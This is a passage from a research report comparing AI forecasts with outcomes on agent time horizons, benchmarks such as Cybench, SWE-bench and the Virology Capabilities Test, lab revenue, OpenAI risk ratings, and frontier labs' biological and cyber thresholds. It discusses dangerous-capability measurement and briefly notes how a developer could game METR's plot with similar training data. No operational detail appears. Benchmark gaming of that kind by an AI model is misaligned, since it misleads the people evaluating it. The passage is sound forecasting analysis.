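| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
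| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate also varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of jobs that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they give to agents, so part of the improvement since March could come from people learning which jobs to delegate.

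The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers still complained about agents' research judgement and "AI slop". Yet the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's staff for three months' access to the best agents.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised, and that Claude itself gave some of the ratings. The figure isn't comparable to OpenAI's rates, which include only work that agents finished without help.

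#### Naam's comparison with METR's horizons

Naam argues that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, citing the OpenAI data and similar figures in Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. He extrapolates METR's horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons for the companies' models are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, he gets 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate of OpenAI's internal horizon, so that estimate must be about 12 minutes.

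A rough check supports that low figure. If the bands are treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints, then METR's curve through the two October success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes.

The gap remains large without Naam's extrapolation. METR's November results put the 50% horizon at roughly 40 hours, 18 times the internal one. If the 80% horizon on METR's tasks is between 4 and 7 hours, as the ratios for earlier models imply, it is 15 to 26 times the internal one. On that estimate, Naam's ratio of 33 is somewhat high and his ratio of 133 is much too high, since 26.7 hours is about four to seven times the 80% horizon implied by METR's results.

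METR and OpenAI count success differently, so the gap does not only reflect a difference in agents' ability on tests and on real work. A task doesn't count as a success in OpenAI's November rates if a researcher steps in once, even if the agent then does it well. In the six months before the September post, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. The success rate including those tasks was therefore more than double the rate for unaided work.

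METR and OpenAI also measure task length differently. METR times people on many of its tasks, while OpenAI uses an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent succeeded. If its estimates are for a researcher who already knows the code, a four-hour task by OpenAI's measure might take one of METR's outside professionals several days.

The most important difference may be that METR chooses tasks with clear instructions that somebody can complete, while researchers sometimes ask for things that are vague or can't be done. If a quarter of their requests were like that, even a perfect agent would succeed only 75% of the time, so it would have no 80% horizon. A few such requests can therefore make the 80% horizon very short while hardly affecting the agent's usefulness on the rest.

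The March figures also bear on Naam's claim that the gap is growing all the time. The same rough method gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes for that month. The 80% horizon barely moved between March and October, but the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months but faster than its long-run trend of seven months. These estimates are approximate, because they use only two success rates from each month and the mix of tasks was changing, but they suggest that progress on internal work looks slow mainly at the 80% success rate.

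Naam's comparison has a more basic problem as evidence of forecast bias. Calculating a signed error requires a forecast of the same quantity that was later measured, but Naam compares OpenAI's measurements with his own extrapolation of benchmark results. He also finds that the horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times the companies' internal ones, but the scenario's graph showed coding horizons of the kind METR measures. His argument is strongest against people who take a 40-hour METR horizon to mean that an AI can do a week of somebody's job alone, since OpenAI's figures suggest something closer to half a morning.

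### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index*, when the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

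That is very fast progress, but measuring a forecast error requires a prediction to compare with the score. A forecast of 20% for November 2026 would have been 21 points too low, and a forecast of 60% would have been 19 points too high. The error also depends heavily on the timing of one release. Anthropic lists about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the 20% forecast would have been only about one point too low if Fable 5.2 had come out a few weeks later.

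### Revenue

The median respondent to the AI 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts the actual figure at $30.4 billion, almost twice as much.

Part of the error came from a low starting figure. The organisers gave respondents a total of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the total for December at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold. The same growth from $6.4 billion would give about $22 billion, making the outcome 1.4 times the forecast instead of 1.9 times. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

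Some respondents may also have misread the question and forecast total revenue for the year instead of annualised revenue, which is the current rate of sales scaled up to a full year. In a fast-growing company, annualised revenue is much higher than revenue over the past twelve months. But of the 33 people who explained their answers, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and only two clearly meant the full-year total. Anyone who multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth rate would have got an annualised answer anyway.

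The same forecasters overestimated public concern about AI, one of its effects outside the laboratory. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

The forecasts in *AI 2027* were closer on revenue. AI Futures Project reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue exceeded the forecast, reaching about $20 billion at the end of 2025 against a prediction of $18 billion. The company's valuation grew more slowly than predicted, reaching $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June.

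Revenue is useful evidence because customers spend their own money on their own work and can stop if the product disappoints them. The 2025 result counts against the idea that people who follow AI closely always expect too much of it in practice. But a company's revenue can double because twice as many people have heard of its product, even if the product has not improved. Revenue also does not show which tasks customers use AI for, or whether the agent finished them alone.

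EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. OpenAI said the rise could reflect a move to more expensive models and changes in how agents work, as well as greater activity. If outside customers behave the same way, some revenue growth comes from them paying more per task.

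## Whether the kind of task explains the difference in error

Besides the kind of task, the scored forecasts differ in author, date and starting score, any of which could affect the error. The table leaves out single events, such as the Olympiad gold medal in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, because they have no starting score.

| Forecast | Kind | Forecasters | Made | Length | Starting score | Forecast was | Source |
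|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and image benchmarks | Mostly fixed answers | Metaculus crowd | From 2019 | 6 months or more | Varied | Too low | Prieto |
| MATH, 2022 | Exam | Hypermind generalists | 2021 | 10 months | 6.9% | Far too low | *AI forecasting one year in* |
| MMLU, 2022 | Exam | Hypermind generalists | 2021 | 10 months | 44% | Too low | *AI forecasting one year in* |
| MATH, 2023 | Exam | Hypermind, Metaculus, Steinhardt | 2022 | 11 months | 50.3% | Slightly low (Hypermind) or slightly high | *AI forecasting two years in* |
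| MMLU, 2023 | Exam | Hypermind, Metaculus, Steinhardt | 2022 | 11 months | 67.5% | Far too low (Hypermind) or slightly low | *AI forecasting two years in* |
| MATH, MMLU, QuALITY | Exam | Superforecasters and experts | 2022 | About 2 years | About 50% on MATH | Too low | Forecasting Research Institute |
| FrontierMath, 2025 | Exam | AI enthusiasts | Turn of 2025 | 1 year | 2%, then 24% | About right | Epoch AI |
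| Cybench, 2025 | Agentic | AI enthusiasts | Turn of 2025 | 1 year | 35% | Too low | Epoch AI |
| OSWorld, 2025 | Agentic | AI enthusiasts | Turn of 2025 | 1 year | 24.5% | Too low | Epoch AI |
| RE-Bench, 2025 | Agentic | AI enthusiasts | Turn of 2025 | 1 year | 0.60 | About right | Epoch AI |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | Agentic | AI enthusiasts | Turn of 2025 | 1 year | 55%, then 72% | Too high | Epoch AI |
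| Developers' time saved | Real work | Developers and outside experts | 2025 | None (existing tools) | None | Far too high | METR |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 | Exam | AI experts | Late 2025 | 1 year | About 7% | Too low | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 50% time horizon, 2026 | Agentic | Cotra | January 2026 | 1 year | 4 h 49 min | Too low so far | Planned Obsolescence |
| 80% time horizon, 2026 | Agentic | Experts and superforecasters | Spring 2026 | 8 months | 1.5 h | Probably too low | Forecasting Research Institute |

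Most of the large errors on exams come from generalists forecasting in 2021 and 2022, while the close forecasts on agentic tests come from AI enthusiasts forecasting around the start of 2025. Nobody in the table forecast an agentic test before late 2024, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effect of the task from the effects of the forecaster and the year.

LiveCodeBench Pro is an exception, because AI experts' forecasts for it were at least 19 points too low in late 2025. This shows that experts can also make large errors on exams, even in later forecasts. But the highest score on the test was only about 7% at the start, as it was on MATH.

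### Forecasts by the same people

Comparisons between forecasts made by the same group at the same time deserve the most weight because they avoid most of this confounding. In the AI 2025 survey, the median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and too low on three of the four agentic tests. If the hypothesis were right, forecasts should have been further below the result on FrontierMath than on the agentic tests. But the FrontierMath median combined very low forecasts made before o3 was announced with somewhat high ones made afterward, so the direction of the comparison depends on which forecasts are used. FrontierMath is also only one exam and can't represent all exams.

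The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from Cotra's own answers to that survey. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she registered them on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3. Her forecasts were too low for FrontierMath and too high for all four agentic tests, as the hypothesis predicts. The o3 announcement explains much of her FrontierMath error. But o3 also raised the SWE-bench Verified record, and she still forecast too high a score on that test.

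The Metaculus crowd underpredicted benchmarks and overpredicted computing power and paper counts. Prieto did not think the biggest surprises were near misses like the first MATH result, where a record-breaking paper came out just before the deadline. But Prieto's analysis has no category for agentic tasks, so it supports only a contrast between benchmarks and other measures of AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel underpredicted scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, an exam, and a few months later probably underpredicted METR's time horizon, an agentic measure.

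Cotra's 2026 predictions show a similar pattern. Progress in mathematics and on long software tasks exceeded her forecasts, while progress in video and logistics was roughly on track in August. She also predicted that the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169 and that the FrontierMath record would reach about 80%. Both forecasts are for 31 December, after which her errors on them can be compared directly with her error on the time horizon.

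The *AI 2027* scenario had errors of different sizes on two measures of how well agents write code. The SWE-bench Verified record rose far more slowly than the scenario predicted, while AI Futures Project found that METR's 80% horizon roughly kept pace with a typical run of its model. Since both measures test agents, the division between exams and agents can't explain the difference.

### Low starting scores and ceilings

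A low starting score, rather than the kind of task, may explain much of the pattern. Scores often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. Suppose ability grows steadily at a rate that takes a score from 7% to 50% in a year. The score initially rises by about 17 points a year, so a forecaster who assumes that pace will continue predicts 24%, which is 26 points too low. On a test that starts at 55%, the same growth in ability takes the score to 94%. That score initially rises by 64 points a year, so the same forecaster predicts 100%, which is about 6 points too high.

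The median forecasts roughly follow this pattern. Their errors were +37.6 points on MATH (starting score 6.9%), +12.6 on OSWorld (24.5%), +20 on Cybench (35%), +10.4 on MMLU (44%) and −7.1 on SWE-bench Verified (55%). MATH is the best check because the exam stayed the same while its starting score changed. When the record stood at 50.3%, the errors of the three second-year forecasts ranged from −4.4 to +5.5 points.

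Forecasters in 2021 could have known about a similar jump on LAMBADA, an earlier language test. A reader of *AI forecasting one year in* pointed out that the best LAMBADA score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost exactly what later happened on MATH.

The S-curve doesn't explain every error. Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were 13.9 points too low from a starting score of 67.5%, and forecasts for FrontierMath made after o3 were too high from a starting score of 24%. The S-curve also can't explain why forecasts of time horizons in 2026 were too low, because a time horizon has no fixed maximum.

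A ceiling on scores limits upward surprises, but it should also make forecasts too high when people overlook it. Epoch AI estimates that the highest possible scores on RE-Bench's seven tasks average 1.82, and some respondents overlooked this ceiling and forecast a higher score.

The supposed ceiling on SWE-bench Verified scores was not firm enough to explain why respondents' forecasts were too high, because Claude Mythos Preview later scored well above it. The benchmark had looked like another case of a ceiling because the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months and OpenAI had found many faulty problems.

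Near a test's ceiling, large differences in ability also appear as small differences in percentage points. A commenter on *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* converted SWE-bench scores into time horizons and found that a rise from 80.8% to 93.9% corresponded to an increase in the 50% horizon from 6 hours to 34.4 hours. The commenter distrusted such estimates because nobody knew the test's true maximum. If the conversion is roughly right, a 7-point forecast error at that level could represent a large error about ability.

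### Developers' attention, unpublished results and learning

Respondents overpredicted results on SWE-bench Verified, which Anthropic often puts first when it announces a model, and underpredicted results on Cybench, which they expected companies to keep quiet about. This is nearly the reverse of what we would expect if forecasters ignored that AI companies work harder on some tests than on others. In that case, their forecasts should be furthest below the results on the tests that companies care about most.

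The second-year exam forecasts don't fit either. Steinhardt wrote in *AI forecasting two years in* that the 2023 MATH record came from work aimed at mathematics, while the MMLU record came from GPT-4 without special training for the test. Yet each of the three groups either underpredicted MMLU by more than MATH or overpredicted MATH. Forecasters may already allow for developers' attention, and sometimes overestimate its effect. Many of those who forecast 1.2 or more on RE-Bench, where the result was 1.13, expected companies to optimise heavily for such tasks.

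Attention could still affect METR's time horizons. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR published a description of each task in one of its main collections, so a developer could raise its score by buying or generating training data for similar tasks. The post does not establish that any developer has done this.

Unpublished results can make forecasts look too high, if a company withholds a score until after the deadline, or too low, if a score already exists when people make their forecasts but comes out later. The MMLU forecast for 2023 looked too low for this second reason. One participant in both the Hypermind contest and the persuasion tournament commented that he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. The Cybench score that the survey's organisers had missed also made forecasts look too low. Secrecy can therefore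 explain individual errors on both exams and agentic tests, but not why errors differ between the two.

If forecasters learn from surprises, their errors should shrink and perhaps change sign, as Steinhardt's did on MATH. One participant in the persuasion tournament cited the first-year result as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". But the superforecasters as a group still gave the eventual MATH score a low probability, and Hypermind's error on MMLU grew in the second year.

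Forecasters can also overcorrect after a slow year. AI Futures Project's staff moved their timelines later during 2025, then wrote in early 2026 that agentic coding had progressed faster than they expected for several months. Cotra raised her horizon forecast sharply in February 2026, and the new figure now looks too high. Learning from past errors explains why these forecasts alternate between too low and too high better than it explains a lasting gap between exams and agentic tasks.

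### Tasks that are easy to check

Some knowledge tests and some agentic tasks can be checked automatically. This helps companies train models, because a program can mark millions of attempts and reward the successful ones. If forecasters underrate this advantage, their forecasts should be too low for every test that a computer can mark, and more accurate or too high for work that needs human judgement.

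In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt reported that he had underestimated AI on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected its 50% time horizon on these tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite. By March 2026 he thought it was around 20 times as long, and that a ratio well over 100 was plausible. He put the horizon on these tasks somewhere between a month and several years.

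Greenblatt argued that easy checking helps in training and also lets an agent correct itself while it works. The agent writes tests, changes its program, runs the tests and repeats, so a bad decision seldom ruins the project. He thought the largest gap was between tasks that an agent can check for itself and tasks that only its trainers can check, and that the gap between tasks only trainers can check and tasks that are hard for anyone to check was much smaller.

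The tests differ in whether a model can check its own work. A model sitting an exam can't see the answers, although its trainers can, and an agent working on SWE-bench Verified likewise can't see the tests used to grade its code. On Cybench, an agent can usually recognise the secret string when it finds it. This difference would explain why respondents underpredicted Cybench and overpredicted SWE-bench Verified. But agents can also measure their own progress on much of RE-Bench, where the median forecast was about right.

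The estimate of 20 is a judgement based on a handful of demonstrations. Greenblatt ran agents on two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years, and judged that the agents completed 3 to 12 months' worth of work. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, sometimes had to tell the agents to keep going, and found the code quality low. On a hard AI research task, the agents made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress, mainly because they were bad at finding and choosing ideas.

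Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with METR, is evidence of a large gap. An agent must rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code and match the original's output. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code in 14 hours, for $251, failing only one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI thinks the job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. METR measured a 12-hour horizon for the slightly older Opus 4.6, and twenty times that is six working weeks, which is within Epoch AI's range. But one success does not establish a 50% horizon, and the model may have seen the original program in training.

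Time horizons can differ even between two sets of automatically scored tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours on unusual machine learning problems, roughly three times METR's figure. The ratio was about six for GPT-5, so the relative gap has narrowed.

*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested the checking explanation most directly and found almost no support for it. The researcher had GPT-5.4 enter each of METR's task environments and rate the task on about 25 features, including whether an agent could check its own score. The researcher then calculated how much better or worse four recent models did on each task than its length predicted. If easy checking helps, models should beat the prediction on tasks where they can check their own score, but they did not clearly do so. The only feature with a significant effect in the expected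 direction was whether known methods were enough to solve the task, and it barely reached significance on one of three measures.

The researcher still believes that AI is unusually strong on some kinds of task. Programs can mark every task in the analysis, so it could not compare work that programs can check with work that needs human judgement. The analysis counts against a simple version of Greenblatt's explanation within METR's suite, but provides little evidence about work outside it.

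Long software projects may also be easy for agents because they divide into short pieces. According to Planned Obsolescence, one of Cotra's colleagues proposed measuring a project's difficulty by how long a large team would take to finish it. A project that takes one person a year but a team two weeks would then count as a two-week task. Much of Greenblatt's factor of 20 could disappear under that measure, even though the agents would be just as useful.

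### Verifiable and hard-to-verify tasks

Sorting forecasts by whether a computer can check the result explains more of the errors than sorting them into exams and agentic tasks. Forecasters underpredicted results on Cybench, OSWorld and the 2026 time horizons. These errors are exceptions to the original hypothesis, but they fit the idea that forecasters underestimate progress on tasks a computer can check. The main exception to that idea is SWE-bench Verified, where faulty tests and a high starting score could explain the error.

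There is much less evidence on tasks that are hard to verify. The only large overprediction for these tasks was of how much time existing AI tools would save experienced developers. The difficulty of checking AI's work may have contributed to that error. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes 18 real tasks from two open-source projects, on which agents often wrote working code that was unusable as it stood because of inadequate tests, poor formatting or low quality. People who judged AI by automatically marked tests would have missed those problems. Greenblatt estimated that horizons on AI companies' internal tasks were only 2 or 3 times shorter than on METR's suite, a much smaller gap than the one he found for easily checked software.

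The few scored forecasts of hard-to-verify work also tend to cover outcomes that somebody found a way to measure. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* suggests that models may gradually get better at tasks like coming up with research ideas without becoming noticeably more useful, and then seem to gain the ability suddenly. Forecasts that looked too high for years could then turn out to be too low within months.

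Several results fit neither way of sorting. Adversarial CIFAR-10 has fixed answers that a computer can check, yet progress was slower than Hypermind's forecasters expected. FrontierMath also has such answers, and progress on it was slower than people who forecast after o3 expected. Making a visual novel takes an agent many steps and a human has to judge the result, but AI probably met Cotra's milestone for one earlier than she expected. Revenue depends on customers using AI in their own work, much of which is hard to check, and the survey's respondents underpredicted revenue by almost half.

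## Forecasts of dangerous capabilities themselves

Most forecasts scored so far are about general abilities such as mathematics and programming. A few people have also forecast abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, mainly in biology and hacking, but only a handful of those forecasts can be compared with an outcome.

### A virology exam

The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a person or a model can troubleshoot virology experiments. Fifty-seven virologists helped develop its 322 multiple-choice questions, which focus on practical laboratory work, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions from their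 specialties.

The subject is practical, but the test is still a knowledge benchmark, because a model can get full marks without running an experiment.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on this test. Most expected this after 2030, according to the institute's July 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Working with SecureBio, one of the test's publishers, the institute found that o3 had matched a top team by April 2025, months after the survey. Matching a team is slightly less than outperforming it, but later models have far outperformed expert virologists, so the forecast was years too late by either standard. Despite their knowledge of biology, the experts, more than three-quarters of whom had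 doctorates, made much the same mistake as the superforecasters.

The institute describes the result as an underestimate of current abilities, so an error of at least five years does not mean that progress ran many times faster than forecast. If an expert answered four months before the result and expected to wait another six years, the pace multiplier would be 18, but most of that would come from the expert not knowing how good existing models already were. The forecasters in METR's first trial with programmers made the opposite mistake and overestimated existing AI.

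Scoring the forecasts this early also gives a one-sided picture. The institute asked about 13 capabilities, and most experts expected them to arrive between 2030 and 2040. Until 2030, the only detectable error in such a forecast is a date that was too late. A second capability, strong performance on long written questions about biological risk, had probably also arrived by July 2025. Both are real misses, but they could be scored this early only because the capabilities arrived sooner than expected.

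### The risk of an epidemic

The same participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists by early 2026.

AI has now met the condition for the second number, but that does not make the number correct. Only the forecast of when AI would reach the test score has been compared with an outcome. Even at the end of 2028, we will have learned little about the risk estimates. If no such epidemic occurs that year, the lower estimate will have given that outcome a 99.7% chance and the higher one 98.5%. A run of years without an epidemic would have to last about 90 years to be three times as likely under a constant annual risk of 0.3% as under one of 1.5%.

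Safeguards make the estimates even harder to check. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The median estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. A long period without an epidemic could therefore mean that the original danger was small or that the safeguards worked.

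A later survey gives a rough check on whether people react to the test score as the experts said they would. After August 2025, when o3 had already matched the virologists, the institute asked 77 other people (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) about a similar outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, the same as the first study's estimate without the AI advance. The fivefold rise that the first group linked to the virology score did not appear, though the two groups differ and some of the second group may not have known about o3's result.

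### Help for novices in the laboratory

The later survey also produced a scored forecast, which erred in the opposite direction from the forecast for the virology exam. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks with little instruction. It randomly gave some of them access to language models as well as the internet. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked the 77 forecasters what share of each group would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

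| Forecasters | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| *Result* | *6.6%* | *5.2%* |

Forecasts for the group with AI were about 22 percentage points too high. Virologists made the largest error, much of it because they overrated beginners, expecting 30% to succeed without AI. Superforecasters' forecast for the internet-only group was close, but they expected AI to double the success rate. None of the differences between the groups of forecasters reached the usual level of statistical significance.

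The results are consistent with five successes among 76 people without AI and four among 77 with it, a difference of one person. With so few successes, the 95% interval for the success rate with AI runs from about 1% to 13%. The overall median forecast of 27% is far above that interval, while the superforecasters' 16% is only slightly above it.

Together, the virology exam and the laboratory trial fit the common view that people underrate AI on tests and overrate its usefulness. They are weaker evidence about agentic tasks, because in the trial people did the work and AI only advised them. The forecasters also had different information, since those in the second survey answered after o3's virology result, which may have led some of them to expect too much.

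Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Thirty left their estimate of outbreak risk unchanged, 26 lowered it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. For a repeat of the trial, they predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues give 25th and 75th percentiles of 6% and 7.5% for the 2026 forecast. In a group of 77, only one possible result, five successes (6.5%), falls in that range, so a trial of that size could easily produce a result outside it by chance.

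### OpenAI's risk ratings

The AI 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gave its own models. The ratings ran from low to critical and described a model's risk before the company added safeguards.

| Risk area | Rise in question | Median probability | Outcome by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Rose |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Rose |
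| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI withdrew the category |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Rose |

All three remaining ratings went up. This is only weak evidence of another underprediction, because the outcome was not very surprising given the forecasts. If the ratings moved independently, the median probabilities imply a 12% chance that all three would rise (0.60 × 0.30 × 0.65). One new model can raise several ratings at once, so the chance could be higher, up to 30% if the ratings moved together as closely as possible.

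The survey's measured accuracy also depends on the disputed chemical and biological rating. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the rating rose and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The survey's median forecasts score 0.26 across the three ratings, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Without the chemical and biological rating, they score 0.14.

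OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025. In May, Binksmith and colleagues said that the chemical and biological question would resolve as ambiguous because the new system tracked those risks differently. Epoch AI later recorded a rise, and its analyst judged that GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old standard for "high". The cybersecurity and autonomy ratings are less doubtful because OpenAI had raised both before it changed the system.

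A rating is partly OpenAI's decision, because the company chooses the tests, judges whether the results meet its own standard and decides what to publish. A cautious company may raise a rating before it has firm evidence, while one that fears scrutiny may delay. In writing about its Deep Research system, OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but it then judged that the later o3 and o4-mini models did not reach the high level. Forecasters therefore had to predict how OpenAI would apply its standard as well as how capable its models would be. Some respondents expected the company to avoid reporting higher risks, but that applies to all the ratings, so it cannot explain why the biological forecast was the lowest.

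Epoch AI thinks that forecast was low mainly because respondents underestimated how much AI could help non-experts, and says this agrees with the biosecurity study. But the forecast that the institute scored in that study was about a virology exam, and Active Site's trial, which did measure help for novices, found less of it than forecasters expected. The rating and the trial can both be accurate, since the trial used models from summer 2025 and GPT-5.2 came later. The rise in the rating is still weak evidence that people underpredict uplift, because no one compared how people performed with and without GPT-5.2 to settle the question.

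### Hacking

Forecasters have predicted hacking ability mainly through Cybench, the set of competition problems on which the AI 2025 survey's median was 20 points too low. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of the research behind *AI 2027*, made a higher forecast for the best model inside the leading American AI company. It also forecast a "hacking horizon", a 50% time horizon for hacking tasks, measured by how long the tasks would take a top team of five professionals.

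| Date | Cybench score | Hacking horizon |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 (estimate) | 40% | 10 minutes |
| December 2025 | 80% | 50 minutes |
| December 2026 | 100% | 5 hours |
| December 2027 | None given | 200,000 hours |

Dean's forecast of 80% for the end of 2025 was probably somewhat too low. The best public score at that point was 82%, but the forecast allowed ten attempts at each problem and referred to internal models, which Dean expected to be ahead of public ones. The forecast of 100% was also late, since Claude Mythos Preview had reached that score by April 2026. AI Futures Project later judged that overall progress in 2025 had been slower than *AI 2027* predicted, but progress on this hacking test was at least as fast as predicted.

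Dean did better than the survey's median respondent but had about three months' more information. The comparison also shows that forecasts of the same hazardous capability for the same date can be quite different.

The hacking horizon is much harder to score. Dean fitted an S-shaped curve to Cybench scores and converted the scores into horizons. Competition problems have clearer goals than real hacking, so Dean treated near-certain success on competition problems of a given length as equivalent to 50% success on real tasks. Dean also assumed that a team attacking a real system would have to try about five approaches, and divided the time by five. A perfect score on problems taking up to 25 hours therefore becomes a horizon of 5 hours.

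By that conversion, AI reached the horizon forecast for December 2026 eight months early. But this only repeats the Cybench result in different units. If real attacks required 20 approaches instead of five, the same score would imply a horizon of 75 minutes. An independent check would require timing professional teams on realistic tasks and giving the same tasks to AI.

The figure for December 2027 depends even more on the scenario. It is 40,000 times the figure for a year earlier, because Dean assumed that AI would make AI research a thousand times as fast by then and that hacking ability would rise with it. If that acceleration does not happen, the error will come mostly from the assumption about AI research and will be weak evidence of how well Dean understood hacking.

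Some security forecasts may never be scored clearly. At a workshop in November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal an advanced AI model from an American company before 2030. The share who agreed is not the probability of a theft, and such a theft could remain secret. At a later session, ten participants gave the US government a 47% chance of discovering a theft within a month.

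### Cybercrime and other harm

Forecasts of actual harm avoid the problem of converting test scores, but they depend on much more than AI's abilities. In May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast the cybercrime losses that victims would report to the FBI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's forecasts, which depend on how fast AI improves by 2030.

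| Year | Losses if AI progress is slow | Losses if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The same growth rate would give about $27 billion in 2026, between the two forecasts. When the 2026 figure comes out, nobody will know which forecast to compare it with, because it will be too early to tell whether progress to 2030 counts as slow or rapid. The losses also include fraud that requires little technical skill. Many respondents expected AI-enabled deception to be a main cause of future losses, so even an accurate forecast would not show that they had predicted AI's ability to break into computers.

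The panel also considered an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median probability of such an event by 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. If one does happen, the median expert estimate was a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. The two expert medians imply a probability of roughly 16% by 2031, so if no such event has happened by then, that would be weak evidence that the experts were too pessimistic.

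Another question was whether the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count the suspension because both models were already public. As with OpenAI's ratings, the answer depended on an institution's decision and the wording of the question, and could change even if the models' capabilities did not.

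## Which kind of test dangerous capability thresholds resemble

Few forecasts of dangerous capabilities have been scored, so people who plan safeguards have to estimate the likely error from forecasts of something else. Which forecasts they should use depends on what AI companies' thresholds require and what evidence a company accepts before it says a model has reached one.

### The thresholds in late 2026

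OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards even during its development. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

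| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: gives people with a basic technical background enough help to create a known threat | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain potentially catastrophic weapons and deploy them |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole production process without people | Replaces the scarce expertise that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
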